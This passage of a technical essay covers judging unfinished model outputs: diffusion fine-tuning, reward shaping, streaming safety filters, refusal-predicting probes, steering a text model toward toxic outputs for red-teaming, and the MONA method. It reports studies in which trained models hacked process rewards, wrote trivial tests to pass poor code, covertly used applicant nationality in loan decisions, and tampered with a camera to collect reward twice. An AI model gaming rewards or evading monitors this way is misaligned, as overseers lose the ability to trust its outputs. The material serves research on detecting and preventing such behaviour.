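| CoCoGen | 4.6 | 0.78 | 77 |
| PIRF | 1.3 | 0.17 | 19 |
| Simulated training data | 16.4 | 1.10 | 14 |

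PIRF had the lowest violation of the methods tested on all five problems, except for Burgers' equation with 20 steps, where CoCoGen's was lower. The gap between PIDM and PIRF is large, but the two methods differ in more than their use of forecasts, so the comparison doesn't measure the forecast error alone.

On four of the five problems, PIRF also scored better than the simulations it learned from. Yuan and colleagues count this as a success, but it could also be a warning, because the score measures agreement with a finite-difference formula on a grid, and a field can score better without being more realistic. This happened in two of their own tests. Updating all the layers for a long time produced unnatural empty regions in the Darcy fields, and removing the limit on weight drift gave Kolmogorov flow its lowest violation but distorted its pattern of swirls.

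### The bias from the starting noise

Training on true final rewards with a KL penalty can still miss the reward-tilted distribution. The usual objective penalises each denoising step for departing from the original model, while the starting noise x_T keeps its ordinary distribution. The best the model can then do from a given start is

q(x_0 | x_T) = p(x_0 | x_T) · exp(λr(x_0) − λV(x_T)).

Averaging over all starts gives

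q(x_0) = p(x_0) · exp(λr(x_0)) · E[exp(−λV(x_T)) | x_0].

The product of the first two factors is the tilted distribution, up to a constant. The third factor, the *starting-value bias*, lowers the share of outputs that come from promising starts, because training can improve what follows a start but cannot make that start more common.

Suppose states A and B from the earlier example are two equally common kinds of starting noise. A ends with a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and B always ends with 1.2. At λ = 2, the tilted distribution gives a reward of 2 about 70% of the time. The fine-tuned model gives it only 49% of the time, because half of its runs still start from B. With a deterministic sampler, x_T fixes x_0, so V(x_T) equals r(x_0) and the best fine-tuned model is the original model.

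Uehara and colleagues avoid the bias by training the starting distribution as well, which requires another model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead change the noise that the sampler adds during fine-tuning. With enough fresh noise early in the run, the finished picture no longer depends on where the run started. Every start then has the same soft value, so the third factor is constant. For a flow model in which t is the share of noise in the mixture, this *memoryless* schedule adds noise with variance 2t/(1 − t) per unit of time. This variance is 0.22 at t = 0.1 and 18 at t = 0.9, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1, which is pure noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that this is the only fine-tuning schedule that gives a model that samples from the tilted distribution with any sampler, including a deterministic one.

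Their training algorithm, Adjoint Matching, repeats four operations:

1. Generate complete pictures from the current model with the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward at each finished picture.
3. Carry that gradient backwards through the original model's steps, to find how a small change at each step would have affected the reward.
4. Adjust the network by least squares, so that its departure from the original model at each step matches the gradient there.

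A text-to-image flow model was fine-tuned with ImageReward and tested on 1,000 new prompts. The table reports image quality as scored by HPSv2, which was not used in training. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt. All the images come from the deterministic sampler.

| Method | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL, through predicted endings | 23.1 | 32.7 |
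| DRaFT-1, through the last step | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40, through the last 40 steps | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching kept far more diversity than DRaFT-1 at about the same quality. Its lead over DRaFT-40 is small, and the difference in diversity between DRaFT-40 and the stronger setting is within the error range. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sending the reward back through many steps, whatever the noise schedule.

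The exact version is slow. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, make the sampler deterministic during training and carry the gradient back through only the last few steps. Truncating the gradient this way cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds on FLUX.2-Klein, an image model with 4 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the deterministic version no longer gives the exact tilted distribution.

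One argument for the truncation is a one-dimensional calculation in which the best correction peaks a fraction σ²/(1 + σ²) of the way from noise to output, where σ² is the variance of the noise and the outputs have a variance of 1. The peak is halfway when the variances are equal, so the calculation favours late steps only when the noise has the larger variance. The experiments are better support. On a smaller image model trained with HPSv2, a stochastic version limited to the last ten steps raised ImageReward from −0.66 to 0.49, compared with 0.27 for DRaFT-1.

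### When per-step rewards do no harm

A single reward at the end gives little information about which of many steps led to it, so reinforcement learning often gives a reward at every step. When these rewards are based on forecasts of the final output, whether they change what the model learns depends mainly on whether training adds up the forecasts themselves or the changes between them.

Suppose an output takes three steps, and the untrained model chooses between two routes with equal probability. The safe route always ends with a reward of 0.8. On the risky route, the untrained model has a 20% chance of ending with a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0, but it can learn the steps that lead to 1 through training. The table shows the forecasts along the safe route and along the successful version of the risky one. These forecasts are exactly right for the untrained model.

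| Route | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final reward | Sum of scores after each step | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Risky | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The safe route has the higher sum of scores because it looks good early, even though it ends worse. The risky route has the higher sum of changes in score, by 0.2, which is exactly its advantage in final reward. The intermediate forecasts cancel, as they do in the particle weights, so the sum of changes is always the final reward minus the forecast at the start.

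This is a case of *potential-based reward shaping*, which adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′. Φ, called a potential, can be any function of the unfinished output. (With discounting, Φ(s′) is multiplied by the discount factor.) Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other per-step bonus has this guarantee, apart from rescaling the reward.

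The forecasts don't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds whatever the potential is, even if it changes during training. A KL penalty doesn't affect the argument either, since shaping shifts the total for every policy by the same amount. But several conditions matter:

- The start must be outside the model's control, like a prompt. A model that could choose its start would gain by choosing one with a low forecast.
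- The true reward must decide the end. If training adds it separately, the potential of a finished output must be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reason: each step takes back the potential that the previous one added, and after the last step nothing is left to take it back.
- Each step must get credit for all later changes. If the first step on the risky route counted only its own change, it would score −0.3 and training would discourage it.

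If a step from an unfinished output s is credited with all the reward from that point on, its credit equals the final reward minus the forecast Φ(s). The forecast therefore acts as a baseline, which can speed up learning but can't change what counts as success.

Practical algorithms may break the exact cancellation. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, bases its reward on the change in a probe of how well the model would do. Because the method then normalises rewards across a group of runs, the paper treats the theorem as support for the design rather than a guarantee for the whole method.

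Other kinds of bonus can also favour length. Ten extra steps that each score 0.8 add 8 to the total if the model is rewarded for each score, but nothing if it is rewarded for the change in score from one step to the next. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can make a model delay the end of a task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which route earns the most reward.

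### A value model in place of the final reward

StitchVM, the value model for noisy images, can also shorten training. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* stops each run at a random noise level and uses the predicted value there as the reward, rather than finishing every picture. In DRaFT, the gradient then reaches high-noise steps without passing through the rest of the run. DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method, normally sorts samples into positive and negative examples by their final reward, and here it uses the predicted value instead.

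The paper tested both on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two training rewards, HPSv2 and a measure of how well the image matches its caption. Training did not use ImageReward or GenEval.

| Method | GPU-hours | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | 128.1 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DRaFT-1 with StitchVM | 94.8 | 1.47 | 0.69 |
| DRaFT-3 | 128.0 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| DRaFT-3 with StitchVM | 100.3 | 1.47 | 0.71 |
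| DiffusionNFT | 191.5 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| DiffusionNFT with StitchVM | 84.7 | 1.50 | 0.68 |

DRaFT improved on both measures, and DiffusionNFT reached the same quality in less than half the time. Training a value model for each of the two rewards takes roughly ten GPU-hours. If the reported totals exclude this training, adding it would remove much of DRaFT's saving in time but not its gain in quality.

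The theory of shaping doesn't predict this success. Stopping at a random point and using the forecast there as the reward gives, on average, the average forecast over all stopping points, which would favour the safe route in the three-step example. The method probably works anyway for two reasons. Images that score highly with a preference model early on usually turn out well, so the conflict in the example may be rare. The value model also predicts the expected reward directly, whereas PIDM scores a blurred average with a physical equation that depends on fine detail.

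### Language models that learn to please the step scorer

In language-model training, per-step rewards usually come from a process reward model, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the models being trained learned to exploit it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame the standard practice of crediting each step with the sum of all later scores. In one of their examples, a solution began with three planning steps, which scored well, and continued with six calculation steps, some wrong. Training on the sum made planning more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

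The method replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7. Under the sum, the faulty third step gets a credit of 0.1, because the score of the good step after it is added to its own. Under the minimum, the first three steps all get −0.6, and the last gets 0 because it comes after the faulty step. Extra steps can no longer raise the total. In practice, the method approximates the minimum by multiplying each score r_i by a weight proportional to exp(−r_i/T), with a small T.

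Cheng and colleagues tested this on three Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Training on sums of process rewards collapsed almost immediately. Training on minimums performed about as well as training on verifiable rewards, which are based on whether the final answer is correct, and needed about 30% as many training steps. The best model combined minimums with 10% verifiable rewards and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. Process rewards can therefore help, although the runs that used them also produced solutions that shrank to one step or none.

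Using the lowest step score as the reward doesn't fully prevent a model from exploiting the scorer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems using only process reward models, without checking any answers. One process reward model estimated the chance of success, and its score for the last step served as the reward. The other was used to detect the first error, and its lowest step score served as the reward. The rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The model learned to produce elaborate but flawed reasoning under the first scorer and to write very little under the second, which left few errors to find. The researchers attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style.

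Rewarding only the last score is equivalent, up to a constant, to rewarding every change between scores, so the intermediate scores cancelled, as the theorem implies. However, training lacked a true reward at the end. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger model might have done better.

A model can raise its average step score by padding a solution with easy, correct steps, although length alone doesn't raise an average. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the reward for a 7-billion-parameter model gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. Both the reward and the number of steps kept rising. Another method in the same study, used without a penalty on the number of steps, shortened solutions to a single step.

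Sometimes per-step rewards don't help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many designs, including rule-based checks of intermediate values and scores from another language model. None gave a useful signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets, and rewards that seemed plausible for linear algebra didn't transfer to logic.

### Exploiting the forecast or exploiting the reward

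A model's training score can rise even though the model is failing in one of two ways. It can exploit the forecast by producing unfinished outputs that score well but don't get the predicted reward once finished. It can also exploit the reward itself, in which case the finished outputs get a high reward but are still bad. Telling these failures apart requires three measurements on the trained model's own outputs: the reward predicted partway through generation, the actual reward of the same outputs once finished, and a quality check not used in training.

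| Forecast | Final reward | Independent check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | The model exploits the forecast |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falling | The model exploits the reward |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The outputs have improved |

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a clear case of the first pattern. The model being trained critiques answers and then judges those answers. The process reward scored how closely the critiques resembled human ones, and the outcome reward scored the judgment. Late in training, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the model had started repeating the same critiques. Tiwari and colleagues' result also fits this pattern if a correct answer counts as the reward.

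PIRF without its limit on weight drift fits the second pattern. It used no forecast, and its finished fields scored better but looked wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in text. A verifier marked long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training on them collapsed within five updates. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, models trained only on rewards for whole solutions learned to append extra material until the developers added format rules.

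Developers can stop a model from exploiting the forecast by improving the forecast, rewarding differences between successive forecasts instead of their sum, or using the true reward at the end. These changes don't fix a reward that scores bad finished outputs highly. Addressing that problem requires a better reward procedure or a tighter limit on how far the model may move from the original.

The independent check has to have different weaknesses from the preference model used in training. Two preference models trained on similar human ratings may share a weakness, and an average score can rise even as all the pictures for a prompt come to look the same. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used a diversity measure to find this loss of variety in DRaFT-1, even though its score had risen on the preference model it hadn't trained on.

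## What an overseer can conclude from an unfinished output

People and automated systems that supervise a model often have to judge its outputs before they are finished. A safety filter may see half an answer while the user is already reading it, and someone training a model may have to reward a step before its consequences appear. How accurate the forecast has to be depends on what the overseer does with it:

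| Use of the forecast | If it is too pessimistic | If it is too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the output | A user loses a harmless answer | Harmful content gets out |
| Sending the output to a stronger check | The check takes extra compute | The stronger check never runs |
| Ranking candidates | A good candidate falls behind | A bad candidate moves ahead |
| Approving a step in training | The model stops taking a useful step | The model learns a harmful one |

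### Why most early alarms are false

Harmful outputs are rare in ordinary use, so even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a check flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the outputs it flags are harmful.

Stopping every flagged output would block about 55 harmless answers for each harmful one, but the flags are still useful for choosing which outputs to check more closely. If a stronger check examines only the flagged outputs, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises 81 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. That makes 62% of its alarms correct, although the two checks together miss 19% of the harmful outputs. The calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently.

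*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. When its score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the system had blocked everything the probe escalated, it would have blocked about 110 times as much traffic.

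Some of the exchanges counted in the 0.05% refusal rate may have been harmful, so it is not a false-alarm rate, and it does not count misses. The clearest gain was in computation, which fell to about an eighth of what a similar earlier two-stage system without the probe needed, though that system had a slightly lower refusal rate (0.036%). The probe and a separate classifier agreed less about which attacks looked harmful than two separate classifiers did, so errors at the two stages are at least partly independent.

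### Judging text as it streams

A filter that runs during generation checks each output many times. If each check has a 1% chance of flagging a harmless output, 20 independent checks will flag 18% of harmless outputs (1 − 0.99^20). To keep the total at 1%, each check could flag only about 1 in 2,000 harmless outputs. Successive checks read mostly the same text, so their errors are not independent, and a 1% rate per check usually produces a total between 1% and 18%.

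A single false alarm does damage because the system can't reverse its decision to stop an answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, allow for this when training Anthropic's earlier filter. At every token, the filter predicts whether the complete output will be harmful. Later in training, its prediction at each point becomes the highest score so far, which matches how the filter is used, where a single high score ends the answer.

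A prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. With improved methods, a version for the same weapons domains had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, and one limited to chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Part of the improvement therefore came from narrowing the subject.

Predicting the label of the full output can give a filter a poor reason to stop. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same harmless paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ordinary training pushes the score towards 50% throughout that paragraph. That forecast is correct for those two answers, but it doesn't justify stopping, since the user has seen nothing harmful yet and the filter can wait for the next words. They train their own probe by averaging scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray spike does not decide the result, and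 by giving most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. Because of this weighting, the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless, so its score is closer to a judgment of the text so far than to a forecast of the ending.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, labels each token of a harmful answer as safe until the harm begins and unsafe from then on. A streaming filter can make two mistakes that a filter for finished text can't. It can flag the opening of an answer that would have stayed harmless, or flag an answer only after the user has read something harmful.

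Their first model could do well on its training data by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer, because 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token. The researchers tested this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The model handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

Further training on matched pairs raised the model's average F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful outputs caught, and 100 is perfect. The new training data targeted the model's earlier mistakes, some of them on these same benchmarks, so the gain on unfamiliar text is probably smaller.

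The report also lists F1 scores for Qwen3Guard, an open family of filters with separate versions for finished and streaming text:

| Model size | Finished answers | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| 4 billion | 83.6 | 81.0 |
| 8 billion | 83.6 | 80.4 |

Judging an answer without seeing the rest of it lowers performance by about three points, which is surprisingly little. The drop may be larger for answers that turn harmful late, if these are as rare in the benchmarks as in typical training data.

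Benchmark scores also don't show how much less reliable alarms become when harmful answers are rarer. On WildGuardTest, where 17% of the answers are harmful, HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 70% of the harmful answers and 4.9% of the harmless ones, so about 74% of its alarms were correct. If only one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

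### Predicting an answer from partial reasoning

Many language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer time to act before the answer exists. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the model would refuse.

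A linear probe on the model's activations predicted whether the final answer would be safe better than any person or model that read the text. On one benchmark with complete reasoning of up to 500 tokens, the probe had an F1 score of 69, with safe answers as the positive class, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the same text and 27 for random guessing. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Reasoning that acknowledged a request was illegal sometimes still led to a harmful answer, so human overseers should be careful about judging by how responsible the reasoning sounds.

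The probe's accuracy rose steadily as it received more of the reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, F1 went from 50 with none to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction requires about half the reasoning. They also found that a probe trained only on complete reasoning forecast the outcome from partial reasoning better than probes trained specifically to forecast it. This suggests that whether the model would refuse or comply was often fixed well before it finished.

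In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this directly on four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances). The word at that position was almost no help in predicting refusal.

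They then cut the reasoning off after 20% and generated eight answers from each fragment. They measured how divided the answers were with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. The average across fragments was below 0.2 for every model. An average of 0.2 would result, for example, if the answers split evenly for a fifth of the fragments and all agreed for each of the rest.

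Forecasting works here because nearly all completions have the same result, so it hardly matters how a forecast averages them. This is bad for the models' developers, however, because it means that later reasoning rarely corrects a poor initial decision.

Chan and colleagues' weaker result at the start does not contradict this. They used different models and a different measure, and they trained their probe on complete reasoning, whereas Ri and colleagues trained theirs at the position where they tested it. Both studies cover only refusal. Forecasting whether an agent will cause damage during a long task may be much harder, since that also depends on what the agent encounters.

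Even the best of these early predictors would be a poor basis for stopping outputs. If a check correctly classifies 88% of harmful outputs and 88% of harmless ones, and one output in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of the outputs it flags are harmful.

Ranking makes better use of such scores. Ri and colleagues also report that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliance with a probability between 0.84 and 0.95. Suppose a check is equally good at ranking harmful outputs above harmless ones, and one output in a batch of 1,000 is harmful. On average, about 50 harmless outputs would rank above it at 0.95 and about 160 at 0.84, so a reviewer working down the list would have far less to read than the whole batch. Ranking becomes risky if the system deletes everything below a cut-off, as in the mathematical searches that discarded every valid solution.

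### Spotting unsafe images during denoising

Image generators can also be checked midway, and several recent detectors work at early steps. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) classifies the noise that the network predicts at a given step. Accuracy was strong at every step tested and only slightly higher at step 50 than earlier, so the developers chose step 5. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) offers a reason why early checks work, which is that the picture largely keeps the features set in the early steps even if someone changes the prompt partway through.

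The detector has to suit unfinished images. *FlowGuard* (2026) compared detectors from step 10 to step 49. Its own detector remained effective at the early steps, while general moderation models and classifiers built for finished images became clearly less accurate. Much of the early error therefore comes from using the wrong detector rather than from a lack of information in the image.

An unfinished output does lack some information. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) notes that the denoised estimate at high noise shows the overall layout but lacks fine detail, so an early check can probably recognise a violent scene but not a banned symbol on a small badge. The stitched value model discussed earlier, which predicts people's preferences rather than safety, also became less accurate as noise increased.

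Stopping early matters less for images than for text. A user reads a streamed answer as the model writes it, but normally sees a picture only when it is finished, so a final check can still block it. Stopping an image early therefore mainly saves computation. *InGuard* (2026) classifies the denoised estimate at a chosen step and cancels the run if it finds a risk. Cancelling after the fifth of 50 steps saves 45 steps. But if one request in 1,000 is unsafe, cancelling every unsafe run at that point saves only 0.09% of total computation. Any larger saving would come from cancelling harmless pictures by mistake. A service with mostly harmless traffic would do better to let doubtful images finish and check the final versions.

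### Finding rare failures on purpose

Safety testers have the opposite problem from filters: they want to see bad outputs, and ordinary sampling rarely produces any. Steering can find them. Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a text diffusion model, towards text that a classifier labels toxic:

| Method | Toxic, steering classifier | Toxic, separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.3% | 1.9% |
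| Best of 8 | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 8 particles | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| The same, with more sampled endings per forecast | 64.7% | 51.7% |

At a rate of 0.3%, a tester would have to draw about 350 independent texts for a 64.7% chance of getting at least one toxic text. The steered text was about as fluent as the unsteered text, as measured by another language model. The toxic rate rose more than 200-fold on the classifier used for steering and about 27-fold on the separate classifier. The separate classifier gives the fairer measure, because steering also finds texts that the steering classifier wrongly labels toxic.

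Searching for failures is probably the safest use of an early forecast. The tester judges the finished text, so a wrong forecast only wastes some computation. Finding no failures proves little, however, because a small population of particles can lose the one partial output that would have led to a failure.

The steered rate also doesn't show how often the model produces toxic text in normal use, but the particle weights can help estimate this. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's toxicity probability and λ = 1, the normalising constant Z is the average toxicity probability of unsteered text. Sequential Monte Carlo gives an unbiased estimate of Z, although with eight particles the estimate may vary a lot between runs.

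### Approving a step by foresight

Early judgments can also shape what a model learns. The previous section showed how training can exploit a forecast, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses forecasts to prevent a different kind of exploitation, called *multi-step reward hacking*. This happens when a model earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want, and no single step would earn that reward alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each step with later rewards, including those from a hack the step made possible.

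Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) credits a step only with

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. Later rewards have no effect on the step's credit. Setting up a later hack therefore earns nothing unless the overseer already thinks the step is a good idea.

Potential-based shaping does the reverse, since only the final reward determines what the model learns. In the earlier three-step example, the first step of the risky route lowers the forecast from 0.5 to 0.2. If approval follows that forecast, MONA discourages the step, and the model takes the safe reward of 0.8 instead of 1.0. This is a loss if the 1.0 reflects a real success, but MONA is meant to keep the model from earning it by exploiting the reward procedure.

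Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- *Writing tests and code.* A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code, which was scored on those tests. The reward for the tests covered their correctness but not how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and poor code that passed them. MONA had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
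- *Loan decisions.* The model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to make nationality affect its decisions. Changing only the nationality in an application changed the results for this model but not for MONA, which scored about as well as possible without that information.
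- *A grid world.* A simple agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera ended the episode. Agents trained to look far ahead learned to interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice. MONA agents pushed in one box, as intended. Noisier approval made the task harder to learn, but an agent that looked a few steps ahead could often still learn it without hacking.

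The main drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it can't easily learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts first took for a mistake. They therefore advised against using MONA on early-2025 models, and proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that simply returns the expected test answers. It removes one incentive, but a model may still have learned bad behaviour elsewhere and can still gain by misleading the overseer who gives the approval.

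### Who finishes the output

Every forecast depends on how a particular generator is expected to complete the output. If someone steers or retrains that generator, the forecast can be wrong even though the unfinished output hasn't changed.

Suppose 2% of a model's completions of some opening are harmful, and these score one point higher than the rest on a reward unrelated to safety. Exact steering with λ = 5 multiplies their odds by e^5, or about 148, so 75% of the steered completions are harmful. A classifier trained on unsteered outputs would still put the opening's risk at 2%. A filter that scores only the text so far avoids this particular error because it doesn't predict what comes next.

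A low rate of alarms doesn't prove that a trained model is behaving well, either. In the loan experiment, a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Its average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both models, although only one used nationality. Training against the monitor may not be why the penalties were low, because the model behaved in much the same way when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

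An overseer can have a real model finish the output and judge the result, but using such rollouts for approval can bring back the original problem. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval, the model in training again learned to pass along the applicant's nationality. The rollouts accurately predicted a faulty reward, so approval based on them rewarded the hack.

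The safety of an approval therefore depends on who completes the task and on whether the overseer sees the result. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly as follows, from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the step would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the model carries on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
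4. The overseer actually finishes the task, and the result sets the approval.
5. The model finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The model finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Options further down the list should generally produce higher measured rewards, because they allow strategies that the overseer wouldn't have thought of. The main experiments used the second option, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be best in many cases. Apart from the frozen-model test, they argue for this order rather than testing it, and they leave a full comparison in a realistic setting to future work.
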